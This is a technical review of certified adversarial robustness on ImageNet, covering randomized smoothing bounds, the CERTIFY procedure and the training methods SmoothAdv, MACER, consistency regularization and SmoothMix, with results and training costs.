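# Progress in certified robustness on ImageNet since the first certified classifiers

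## What a certified radius is, and the first ImageNet results, 2018 to 2019

A certified classifier returns a label for an image and a number, the certified radius, with a mathematical proof that no change to the image smaller than that radius can alter the label. This guarantee is called certified robustness. ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, is the large benchmark for testing such guarantees. Nobody had a certified classifier for ImageNet until 2018. Those that appeared in 2018 and 2019 all add random noise to many copies of the image, classify each copy, and use the average or majority result.

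A guarantee is useful because an attacker can alter an image slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, and make a network mislabel it even though the network labelled the original correctly. The altered image is called an adversarial example. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) give the classic example of a small sticker on a stop sign that could make a self-driving car read it as a yield sign.

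A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel, which this literature usually scales to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation is a second list of the same length that the attacker adds to the first. Its size can be measured by its ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The main alternative, the ℓ∞ norm, is the largest single change. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.0 can change one pixel by all 255 steps of an ordinary 8-bit image, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8. Spread evenly over the whole image, it changes each value by less than one step. These perturbations are small, and the radii in this field stay small throughout.

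### Surviving attacks and having a proof

Most early defences against adversarial examples came with no proof that they worked. Their designers attacked the defended network with the methods they knew and reported how often the attacks failed. Stronger attacks later broke many of these defences, including one called model distillation. The most durable of these empirical defences is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and adds them to the training set. But as Cohen and colleagues point out, even when an adversarially trained network's prediction holds up, this shows only that one particular attack failed to find a perturbation that changes it, and such a perturbation may still exist.

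A certificate for a classifier g at an image x with radius r is a claim that g(x + δ) = g(x) for every perturbation δ with ℓ2 norm below r. The field's main score, certified accuracy at radius r, is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0 only the label matters, so the score is ordinary accuracy on unperturbed images, or clean accuracy. At any larger r, it is a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy against every attack of that size, including attacks not yet invented.

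Proofs of this kind existed before 2018, but only for small networks. Exact methods translate the network into a logic or integer-programming problem and use a solver to check whether any perturbation within the radius changes the prediction. Cohen and colleagues reported that nobody had scaled these methods beyond networks with about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network computes), and that even those networks had to be trained in a way that limited what they could learn.

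Conservative methods take less computation. They either prove that an image is safe or give no answer, and they may give none even when the image is safe. Some compute, layer by layer, a set that contains everything a perturbed input could produce. Others bound the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. Multiplying the layers' bounds gives a bound for the whole network, but it gets looser with every layer and soon becomes useless on an expressive network. A network can be trained to make its own bound tight, but this constrains it heavily. The largest certified networks of the time were so constrained that many of their weights had gone to zero. Many of the methods also worked only with particular building blocks and could not handle others that large image classifiers rely on, such as batch normalization. Lecuyer and colleagues note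 that one team had called parts of its own defence "completely infeasible" on ImageNet.

### PixelDP

Lecuyer and colleagues got round the problem by not analysing the network at all. Their method, PixelDP, adds random noise near the input and takes its guarantee from differential privacy, a theory about databases. A randomized computation A is differentially private, with parameters ε and γ, if for any two databases d and d′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

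P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(d′) ∈ S) + γ.

Swapping one record in the database barely changes the probability of any outcome, so the outcome reveals little about any one record. The same inequality describes robustness if the database is an image, the records are its pixels, and "differ in one record" is replaced with "lie within ℓ2 distance L of each other". A small change to the image then barely changes the probability of any output of the noisy network.

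The step from there to a certificate is short. The network gives each label a score between 0 and 1, and PixelDP averages that score over many draws of the noise. Lecuyer and colleagues proved that the averages obey the privacy inequality too. An attacker within distance L can therefore push the winning label's average down by a factor of at most e^ε, after a deduction of γ, and can lift a rival's average by at most the same factor, plus γ. The winner keeps its lead whatever the attacker does if

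(winner's average) > e^(2ε) · (rival's average) + (1 + e^ε) · γ.

For the ImageNet networks they set ε = 1 and γ = 0.05. At those values the winning class's average score must exceed about 7.4 times the runner-up's plus 0.19, which is a demanding margin. For a given amount of noise, one can also solve for the largest L at which the condition still holds on a particular image, and that L is the image's certified radius.

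The designer can choose where to add the noise, because any further processing of a differentially private output stays differentially private. The guarantee therefore carries through the rest of the network, which made ImageNet feasible. Lecuyer and colleagues placed a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, in front of Inception-v3, a ready-made ImageNet classifier from Google. The autoencoder had three convolutional layers, with the noise added after the first, and took little compute to train. They then fine-tuned Inception-v3 behind it for 20,000 steps, keeping the autoencoder's weights fixed. If training is free to scale up the weights of the layer before the noise, the signal grows until the noise no longer matters, and the guarantee is void. To prevent this, they corrected that layer after every step of the autoencoder's training so that it could not increase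 the ℓ2 norm of any change to the input.

Inception-v3 had a clean accuracy of 77.5% without a defence. Lecuyer and colleagues built three protected versions, for attack sizes L of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, and the noise added for each size cut clean accuracy to 68.3%, 57.7% and 37.7%. The 0.1 version had a certified accuracy of 59% for attacks smaller than 0.09, and the 0.3 version had 40% for attacks up to 0.2. These were the first certified accuracies for ImageNet, and the radii were tiny. An attack with an ℓ2 norm of 0.09 can change a single pixel value by about 23 steps out of 255 if it changes nothing else.

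The same networks did much better against real attacks than their certificates guaranteed. When Lecuyer and colleagues attacked with perturbations of norm 0.5, the undefended network fell to 11% accuracy, while the PixelDP network for L = 0.1 stayed above 60%. Either the attack was too weak or the proven bound was too loose, and the next two papers showed that the loose bound accounted for a good part of the gap.

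Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, put the Gaussian noise directly on the pixels, counted which label came out how often, and replaced the privacy inequality with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie. Their argument has two halves. The divergence between a noisy x and a noisy x + δ is a simple function of the norm of δ and the noise level, and running both through a classifier can only shrink it. On the other side, the most frequent label cannot change unless the divergence between the two sets of label frequencies exceeds a threshold that depends only on the frequencies p₁ and p₂ of the two leading labels. Putting the halves together gives a certified radius of

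L = σ · √( −(2/a) · log( 1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2 · (½(p₁^(1−a) + p₂^(1−a)))^(1/(1−a)) ) ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and one picks the order a > 1 that makes L largest. When the two leading labels are far apart, which Li and colleagues call the most common case in practice, the result is more than twice PixelDP's. They also changed how the network trains, with a penalty for answering differently on clean and noisy copies. For ImageNet they published only a plot, in which their curve runs above PixelDP's. Their final version concedes that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had meanwhile found a tighter ℓ2 bound.

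### A tight radius for a majority vote

Cohen and colleagues dropped differential privacy altogether and gave the method the name it has kept, randomized smoothing. It starts from any classifier f, the base classifier, which for ImageNet is an ordinary neural network. The smoothed classifier g labels an image x with whatever class f returns most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ lands on every pixel value:

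g(x) = the class c that maximizes P(f(x + noise) = c), with noise drawn from N(0, σ²I).

So g is a majority vote (strictly, a plurality) over noisy copies. Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning class A, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse, so that Φ(2) = 0.977 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) = 2. The theorem is that g returns A on every x + δ whose perturbation δ has an ℓ2 norm below

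R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The formula depends on f only through its vote shares. The number of layers and the kind of activation don't matter, and f may even be random. The method therefore scales to networks with millions of weights, because certifying a prediction requires estimating only two probabilities.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, where p_B = 1 − p_A and the radius reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). We know only that f returns A on at least a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. We want to be sure that, after a perturbation δ, it still returns A on more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ. So we consider the least favourable f, which meets the first condition but returns A on as few noisy copies of x + δ as possible.

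Moving the centre of the noise from x to x + δ makes some points more likely and others less, and the ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. To lose the most votes at x + δ for the fewest at x, an f should therefore give up class A exactly at the points furthest along δ. (Statisticians know this as the Neyman–Pearson lemma, where it identifies the best test between two hypotheses.) The worst case is thus a linear classifier. It returns A on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and the other class beyond it. For f to have exactly a share p_A of the votes at x, the boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Now shift the noise towards the boundary by the length of δ, written ‖δ‖, and the share of votes for A falls to

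Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the radius R in the theorem. Geometrically, R is the distance from the image to the boundary of the worst possible classifier that fits the observed vote.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, later proved the same formula in a way that explains the factor of one half. They showed that Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share, as a function of the image, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. A perturbation δ can therefore lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most the same amount. The gap between them shrinks by at most 2‖δ‖/σ, so the two values cannot meet until ‖δ‖ reaches σ/2 times the original gap. The base classifier need not be smooth, because the noise alone makes the smoothed classifier smooth.

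Cohen and colleagues call their bound tight because proving a larger radius would require knowing more about the base classifier f than its vote shares at x. For any perturbation longer than R, there is a linear base classifier with exactly the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed prediction changes. A given network may still be robust beyond R. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional example in which the smoothed classifier returns the same class everywhere, so its true radius is infinite, but the vote at one point is so close that the theorem certifies almost no radius there. For a real network, the true radius lies somewhere between R and infinity.

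For a fairly confident vote, with p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the PixelDP formula, as Cohen and colleagues restate it, gives a radius of 0.55σ. The Rényi bound gives 1.91σ and the tight bound gives 2.33σ. The noise and the network are the same in all three cases, so the roughly fourfold gain from PixelDP to the tight bound came from better mathematics alone. No further gain of this kind was possible, because the tight bound already gives the largest radius that can be proved from vote shares under Gaussian noise.

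### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure, CERTIFY, runs as follows for one image:

1. Make 100 noisy copies, run the base classifier on each, and take the most frequent label as a guess at the winning class.
2. Make 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many of them get that label.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on p_A that holds with probability 99.9%. The tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard one for yes-or-no samples.
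4. If the bound is above one half, return the label with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

CERTIFY uses separate batches to choose the winner and measure its share. If it used the same samples for both, a class that came out ahead by luck would also have its share overstated, and the 99.9% confidence would no longer hold. With separate batches, a wrong guess in step 1 does little harm because that class will almost certainly fail to clear one half in step 4. CERTIFY also does not estimate p_B. It assumes the worst case, in which every vote not cast for the winner goes to a single rival, and sets p_B to 1 − p_A. Cohen and colleagues found this close to what happens in practice, so the assumption reduces the certified radius only slightly.

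Each image's radius has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so the paper calls its scores "approximate" certified accuracy. It also derives a correction that turns an approximate score into a proper lower bound. At 99.9% confidence, the correction lowers a score of 49% on 500 images to about 48%. The paper treats this difference as negligible and leaves the correction out of its tables. The certificate also applies to the ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies. A real system votes over a finite number, so an attacker who stays just inside the radius may be able to bring the vote so close to even that the system abstains.

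The higher the noise level σ, the smaller the p_A needed to certify a given radius. For a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25, Φ⁻¹(p_A) must be at least 0.5/0.25 = 2, so p_A must be at least Φ(2) = 97.7%. The label must receive about 97.9% of the 100,000 votes, because the confidence bound is slightly below the observed share. The same radius requires a p_A of only Φ(1) = 84.1% at σ = 0.5 and 69.1% at σ = 1.0.

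A larger σ also makes the voting harder. On a 224 by 224 image, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 97, and with σ = 0.5 about 194. A perturbation of length 0.5 or 1 is tiny by comparison, which is one intuitive reason why smoothing works. But the noise also hides detail that the classifier needs. Raising σ therefore increases the radius that a given vote certifies, but leaves fewer images with a lopsided vote for the correct class.

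Sampling sets a further limit. Suppose that all n noisy copies get the same label. Even then one cannot conclude that p_A is 1. A class with probability p wins all n draws with probability pⁿ, and the confidence bound is the value of p at which this equals the permitted failure probability α. Solving pⁿ = α gives p = α^(1/n), so the largest radius that CERTIFY can ever return is

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

The sampling ceiling is the largest radius that can be certified from n samples. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the lower bound on p_A is at most 0.99993, so the ceiling is about 3.81σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25, 1.91 for σ = 0.5 and 3.81 for σ = 1.0. Certified accuracy falls gradually as the radius grows, then drops to zero at the ceiling. Taking more samples raises the ceiling very slowly. It is 3.20σ with 10,000 samples and 4.35σ with a million, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million, so in practice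 certifying large radii requires more noise.

### The 2019 baseline

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but smoothing works poorly with one that was not trained on noisy images. Noise at these levels changes images so much that noisy and clean photographs hardly overlap, so a network trained on clean photographs can't be expected to label noisy ones correctly. Like Lecuyer's team, Cohen and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise to the training images. In their main experiments, they used the same noise level, σ, for training and for the vote. A mismatch between the two lowered certified accuracy, and too little noise in training seemed to do more harm than too much. Their base classifier was a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, which took about three days to train on four graphics cards.

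Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. At that rate, the full validation set of 50,000 images would have taken about two months for each noise level on the same hardware. The evaluation instead used every hundredth image, for a total of 500, so each image changes the score by 0.2 percentage points. Predicting a label without certifying a radius took only 0.15 seconds per image with 100 noisy copies.

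These are the results, in per cent of the 500 images:

| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 2.5 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

Later work uses the best entry in each column as its baseline: 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 29% at 1.5, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. No single classifier achieves all five. A user has to choose a noise level in advance, and the level that gives 12% at radius 3.0 lowers clean accuracy from 67% to 44%.

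The summary table at the front of the paper by Cohen and colleagues wrongly lists σ = 0.50 as the best noise level for radius 2.0, with 19% certified and a clean accuracy of 57%. The ceiling on the certified radius at σ = 0.50 is 1.91. The detailed results in the appendix give zero for σ = 0.50 at radius 2.0 and put the 19% under σ = 1.00. The 19% that Salman and colleagues reprint as their baseline is therefore correct, but the classifier that achieves it has a clean accuracy of 44%.

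Smoothing with the tight bound was a large advance over PixelDP. PixelDP had certified 40% of images at a radius of 0.2, while smoothing with the tight bound certified 49% at 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. The radii, the networks and the point at which noise was added all differed, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the bound. But Cohen and colleagues also applied all three bounds to the same smoothed ImageNet classifier, at σ = 0.25, and their own bound certified the most.

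The guarantees were still modest in absolute terms. A certificate needs an ℓ2 radius of about 1.52 to cover an attacker who may shift every colour value in the image by one step out of 255. Salman and colleagues calculated that the 2019 classifiers met that standard on 28.6% of images.

The formula for R has no term for resolution, but larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise. Cohen and colleagues use this to show that any smoothed classifier for small images yields one for images twice as wide and twice as high, with the same predictions and double the radius. Radii on ImageNet are therefore not comparable with radii on CIFAR-10, the dataset of 32 by 32 pixel images on which most methods in this field are first tested.

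The table also shows where there was room to improve. At σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier labels 67% of the images correctly and certifies 49% at radius 0.5. The 18-point gap consists of images on which the correct class wins the vote but with less than the 97.7% share required for that radius. At σ = 0.50, the same radius requires only 84.1%, and the gap narrows to 11 points, but the extra noise lowers clean accuracy by 10 points. With the formula for R fixed, certifying more images at a given radius required base classifiers that recognize more images through the noise or vote more consistently on the images they do recognize.

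## Training networks to vote consistently under noise, 2019 to 2021

Between 2019 and 2021, four methods of training the base classifier raised certified accuracy. They aimed to increase p_A, the winning label's share of the vote. All four kept the radius formula and CERTIFY procedure of Cohen and colleagues, and on ImageNet they also kept the same network, a ResNet-50.

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, does little to raise p_A once it is high. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Suppose that p, averaged over the noise, equals the share of votes for that class. Raising it from 50% to 60% cuts the loss by 0.18 and adds 0.25σ to the certified radius. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.76σ to the radius but cuts the loss by only 0.009. Ordinary training therefore concentrates on images that the network gets wrong or barely right, while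 large radii need near-unanimous votes. At σ = 1.0, for example, a radius of 3.0 requires a p_A of 99.87%.

### SmoothAdv: attacking the averaged prediction

Salman and colleagues adapted adversarial training to smoothed classifiers and called the result SmoothAdv. Adversarial training needs an attack, and an attack normally follows a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image hurts the prediction most. A vote count has no useful gradient, because a tiny change to the image usually flips none of the sampled votes. So they attacked the network's class probabilities instead. Write F(x)_y for the probability that the network gives the correct class y on image x. The attack looks for the image x′ that maximizes

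−log E[ F(x′ + noise)_y ], subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where E is the average over Gaussian noise and ε is the largest perturbation allowed in training.

A similar-looking objective, which Cohen and colleagues had suggested and found ineffective, takes the logarithm first and averages afterwards:

E[ −log F(x′ + noise)_y ].

An example with two noisy copies shows how the SmoothAdv objective differs from the averaged loss. Suppose one perturbation leaves the correct class with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 on the two copies, and another leaves it with 0.3 on both. The first perturbation flips one vote and leaves the other safe, while the second probably flips both. The SmoothAdv objective is higher for the second perturbation (1.20, against 0.80 for the first). The averaged loss is higher for the first (3.51, against 1.20 for the second), because the log loss on the copy with probability 0.001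 is very large. Maximizing the averaged loss therefore produces images on which some noisy copies are badly misclassified while the majority may still be classified correctly.

The gradient of the averaged loss gives every noisy copy equal weight in the attack's next step, whereas in the gradient of the SmoothAdv objective, the chain rule weights each copy by the probability the network still gives to the correct class. Copies that are already misclassified therefore have little effect on the step, which is determined mostly by the copies still classified correctly.

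For each training image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw m samples of Gaussian noise.
2. Starting from the image, take T gradient steps that increase −log of the mean correct-class probability over the m noisy copies. After each step, pull the result back to within ε of the original if it has strayed too far.
3. Add the same m noise samples to the finished adversarial image and train the network to give all m copies the correct label.

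Reusing the same noise samples throughout is meant to stabilize the attack. The permitted perturbation ε starts at zero and grows over the first ten passes through the training data (epochs), so the network first learns on unattacked images. Salman and colleagues also tried a second attack, DDN, which looks for the nearest image that the network mislabels, whereas the first attack looks for the worst image within ε.

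On ImageNet they reduced computation by using a single noise sample, with either one ordinary attack step or two DDN steps. With m = 1, the average covers only one noisy copy, so the two objectives above are identical. The order of logarithm and average therefore cannot explain the ImageNet gains, though it matters when training with several samples and when attacking trained classifiers. The SmoothAdv attack with one noise sample was weaker than an ordinary attack on the base classifier when tested on the CIFAR-10 models of Cohen and colleagues, but it grew stronger as the number of samples rose, up to about 128.

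Even with a single noise sample, SmoothAdv differs from ordinary adversarial training because it attacks the noisy image rather than the clean one. Salman and colleagues tested two versions of ordinary adversarial training, one that trained directly on the perturbed images and one that added Gaussian noise to them first. They used the noise levels and perturbation sizes from their CIFAR-10 experiments, again with m = 1, and both versions certified less than SmoothAdv. The first fails because, as in clean training, the network never learns to label noisy images. The second probably fails because a perturbation that fools the network at the clean image need not fool it at the noisy images, where the vote takes place. Noise with σ = 0.25 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 14 in ℓ2 norm, while the perturbations had a norm of at most 2.

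Training with more noise samples improved accuracy when there was enough compute to do so. In one series of CIFAR-10 experiments at σ = 0.25 and ε = 1.0, increasing the number of samples from one to eight raised clean accuracy from 64% to 73% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 53% to 56%. Results from the ImageNet classifiers trained with a single sample may therefore understate the accuracy the method can reach.

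Salman and colleagues clearly improved on the 2019 baseline on ImageNet. Choosing the best classifier for each radius, they certified 56% of images at radius 0.5, up from 49%. The share rose from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0 and from 9% to 17% at radius 3.5. Clean accuracy fell by about two points at the first two radii, from 67% to 65% and from 44% to 42%, and by nine points at the third, from 44% to 35%. Against an attacker who may shift every colour value by one step out of 255, they raised the share of protected images from 28.6% to 38.2%.

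The votes became more lopsided. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2.0, CERTIFY abstained on 29.5% of images with the best classifier of Cohen and colleagues, and on 13.2% with the best SmoothAdv classifier. Only σ = 1.0, among the noise levels tested, can certify that radius. Extra training data, by contrast, helped mainly at small radii. Pre-training on a downsampled version of ImageNet raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73% to 80% at radius 0.25, but only from 18% to 19% at radius 2.0.

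Training with a larger ε generally lowers certified accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones, but only up to a point. At σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, raising ε from 0.5 to 4.0 in the one-step attack lowered clean accuracy from 63% to 49% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 54% to 45%. Sampling limits CERTIFY to radii of at most 0.95 at that noise level, so most of the added robustness was at radii it could not certify.

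### MACER: maximizing the radius itself

Training against attacks enlarges the certified radius indirectly. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) instead puts the formula for the radius into the training loss. A smoothed classifier can fail at a given radius by mislabeling an image or by labeling it correctly but with too small a radius, and the loss has a separate term for each kind of failure.

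The radius term must have a gradient, so they too replace votes with probabilities. Let q_y be the network's probability for the correct class, averaged over k noisy copies, and q_B the highest average for any other class. They prove that if the classifier picks the class with the highest average probability, the formula of Cohen and colleagues still gives a certified radius when q_y and q_B replace the vote shares p_A and p_B. To bring the averages closer to real votes, they multiply the network's raw scores by 16 before converting them to probabilities, which pushes each probability towards 0 or 1. They use this scaling only in the radius term, because it can make training unstable elsewhere.

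Simply maximizing this radius fails for a numerical reason. The slope of Φ⁻¹ is 2.5 at a probability of 0.5, about 300 at 0.999, and grows without limit from there, so a few very confident images would swamp every update. Zhai and colleagues therefore use a hinge, a penalty that shrinks as the radius grows and stops at zero. Writing ξ for Φ⁻¹(q_y) − Φ⁻¹(q_B), the loss for one image is

−log q_y + (λσ/2) · max(γ − ξ, 0),

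where the second term applies only if the averaged prediction is already correct. The weight λ sets how much the radius counts, and γ sets where the penalty stops. They used γ = 8, which corresponds to a radius of 4σ. That is slightly above the sampling ceiling of 3.81σ, so an image leaves the penalty at about the point where further robustness would stop showing in the results.

MACER has no attack loop, so it avoids the forward and backward pass that each attack step requires before a weight update. It does need multiple noisy copies of each image to estimate the averages. Zhai and colleagues used 16 copies per image on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet.

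### Penalizing disagreement between noisy copies

Average probability is an imperfect proxy for the share of votes a class receives. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.3 on every noisy copy, with none of the other 999 ImageNet classes above 0.1. The correct class would win every vote, and CERTIFY would return the largest radius possible. Because the average probability is only 0.3 (before MACER's rescaling), SmoothAdv and MACER would still train the network to raise it, although this would not improve the certificate.

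Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, drop the approximation. They start from a simple sufficient condition. If the network's output on an image is the same whatever the noise, all votes agree and the radius is as large as it can be. So they add a penalty for disagreement. For each image they draw m noisy copies, compute the mean F̄ of the network's m outputs, and minimize the average over the copies of

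CE( F(x + noise), y ) + λ · CE( F(x + noise), F̄ ).

CE(a, b) is the cross-entropy of prediction a against target b. The first term is the ordinary loss on noisy images. The second compares each copy's output with the mean output of all the copies.

The second term can be split into two parts. One measures how far each output lies from the mean, and the other is the entropy of the mean, which is high when the mean spreads its probability over many classes. The entropy part matters because a network can trivially produce consistent outputs by giving every class the same probability on every copy. Jeong and Shin tried two penalties that measure only disagreement, and when λ was large, both often drove the outputs close to this useless uniform distribution.

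Two copies per image worked nearly as well as four or eight, so the method takes about twice as much compute as ordinary training on noisy images. Its only important new setting is λ.

Jeong and Shin's penalty resembles the 2018 one of Li and colleagues, which compares noisy copies with the clean image. But the older penalty also requires the network to label clean images well, even though the smoothed classifier runs the network only on noisy ones. Jeong and Shin compared the two penalties by average certified radius (ACR), the mean certified radius over the test set with mislabelled images counted as zero. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, plain training with noise gave an ACR of 0.525. The older penalty did not improve on this, giving 0.521, while their own gave 0.737.

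### SmoothMix: lowering confidence nearby

A certified ball around an image can't extend into a region where the smoothed classifier returns another class. In *SmoothMix*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021) suspected that smoothed classifiers' overconfidence in such regions limits the size of the ball. On CIFAR-10 test images at σ = 0.5, a smoothed ResNet-110 gave the correct class an average of 66.4% of the vote. At adversarial points within a distance of 5, the leading wrong class averaged 82.0%. The classifier was more confident on attacked images than on the originals, even when the attacked images had lost the features of their own class without gaining those of another.

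SmoothMix trains this confidence down in three steps. It first finds an adversarial image x̃ with the SmoothAdv attack, but with no fixed limit ε, so that x̃ can lie well outside the range of ordinary adversarial training. It then blends the original and adversarial images, with a mixing share t drawn at random between 0 and ½:

mixed image = (1 − t) · x + t · x̃,

mixed target = (1 − t) · (averaged prediction on x) + t · (equal probability for every class).

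Finally, it trains the network on noisy copies of the mixed image with the mixed target, alongside ordinary training on noisy copies of the original. A weight η controls how much the mixed images count. The closer a mixed image is to x̃, the less confident the network should be. The share of x̃ in the mix stops at one half because x̃ sometimes still looks like a member of a real class, and training the network to be completely unsure about such an image would be harmful.

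SmoothAdv trains the network to keep the original label for adversarial images up to a distance of ε, whether or not the altered image still shows the object, while SmoothMix sets no distance limit and only trains the network not to be confident in another label. Jeong and colleagues tested limits on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and found that any hard limit on the distance made SmoothMix worse. They also offer a combination with SmoothAdv that adds little computation, in which the image from the first step of the attack already run replaces the clean image in the ordinary loss.

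The evidence that SmoothMix improves on consistency regularization is mixed. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, SmoothMix with the one-step addition reached an ACR of 0.737, the same as Jeong and Shin had already reported for consistency regularization with a heavier penalty. Jeong and colleagues present the result as a significant gain over their own consistency baseline, which scored 0.720. Compared with the heavier-penalty model, SmoothMix has higher clean accuracy (61.8% against 59.0%) but lower certified accuracy at radius 1.75 (19.8% against 21.0%), so the two seem to be at different points on much the same trade-off.

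### Accuracy and cost on ImageNet

The table compares three of the methods against plain noise training on ImageNet, all using a single ResNet-50. The SmoothAdv rows show the classifier that Zhai and colleagues selected at each noise level because it had the largest ACR. The consistency rows come from Jeong and Shin, who tested two noise levels with λ = 10. All figures are percentages, and a dash marks a radius above the sampling ceiling.

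| σ | Training | Clean | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Noise only | 67 | 49 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 65 | 56 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 0.25 | MACER | 68 | 57 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 0.50 | Noise only | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | – | – | – |
| 0.50 | SmoothAdv | 54 | 49 | 43 | 37 | – | – | – |
| 0.50 | MACER | 64 | 53 | 43 | 31 | – | – | – |
| 0.50 | Consistency | 54 | 48 | 41 | 37 | – | – | – |
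| 1.00 | Noise only | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |
| 1.00 | SmoothAdv | 40 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 27 | 25 | 20 |
| 1.00 | MACER | 48 | 43 | 36 | 30 | 25 | 18 | 14 |
| 1.00 | Consistency | 41 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 25 | 22 | 18 |

Some SmoothAdv entries are one or two points below the headline results of Salman and colleagues, who report 45%, 38%, 28% and 26% at radii 1.0 to 2.5. Later papers use the best entries in the same paper's table of individual ImageNet classifiers, which are 43%, 37%, 27% and 25%. A two-point difference is ten test images, which is too few to rank methods.

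MACER has the best clean accuracy at every noise level and leads clearly at radius 0.5 for the two higher noise levels. SmoothAdv leads at the largest radii, with 20% certified accuracy at radius 3.0 against MACER's 14%. Consistency regularization follows SmoothAdv closely throughout, using one fixed setting of λ and no adversarial attack during training.

Zhai and colleagues claim that MACER beats SmoothAdv overall on average certified radius (ACR), but its lead is small, at 0.831 to 0.815 for σ = 0.5 and 1.008 to 1.003 for σ = 1.0. Jeong and Shin list ACRs of 0.825 and 1.040 for SmoothAdv classifiers with the same certified accuracy at every radius in the table, which puts SmoothAdv ahead at σ = 1.0. They also found that MACER's CIFAR-10 results came from 500 consecutive test images. On the full test set, MACER's ACR at σ = 0.25 fell from 0.556 to 0.531, below the 0.544 they measured for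 SmoothAdv. ACR is also a questionable way to rank methods with close results, since very large radii on easy images can raise it.

The ranking is clearer for training time. Zhai and colleagues timed three methods on ImageNet at σ = 0.25, using the same four graphics cards. Plain noise training took 54 hours, MACER 118 and SmoothAdv 193. MACER's lead over SmoothAdv is larger per epoch, at 59 minutes against 129, because they trained MACER for 120 epochs and SmoothAdv for 90. The published timings for consistency regularization are from CIFAR-10, where Jeong and Shin used one card at σ = 0.5. They measured 4.6 hours for plain noise training, 8.7 with consistency regularization added, 14.1 for MACER and 23.1 for SmoothAdv. SmoothAdv took longer relative to plain noise training than it had on ImageNet, where Salman and colleagues had limited the attack to one or two steps.

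Finding good settings takes additional computation. Salman and colleagues trained hundreds of CIFAR-10 classifiers to find their best ones. Jeong and Shin took the best SmoothAdv settings for one CIFAR-10 network and used them on two others. The ACR was slightly lower than with the default settings, while the λ in their own method carried over without adjustment.

### Which images get the training effort

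Each method has a setting that trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy at large radii: ε in SmoothAdv, λ in MACER and consistency regularization, and η in SmoothMix. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, for example, raising λ from 10 to 20 in consistency regularization increased certified accuracy at radius 1.75 from 16.1% to 21.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 64.8% to 59.0%.

Clean accuracy trades off against certified accuracy at large radii because the two scores depend on different images. For example, at σ = 1.0 with only two classes in contention, raising the correct class's share of the votes from 49% to 51% makes an image's prediction correct, with a negligible certified radius of 0.025. On another image, a similar gain of about two percentage points, from 97.7% to 99.87%, increases the certified radius from 2.0 to 3.0. Only the first improvement raises clean accuracy, and only the second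 raises certified accuracy at radius 3.0. A network of fixed size that already performs poorly under heavy noise can't make every such improvement at once, so the loss function in effect determines which ones it makes.

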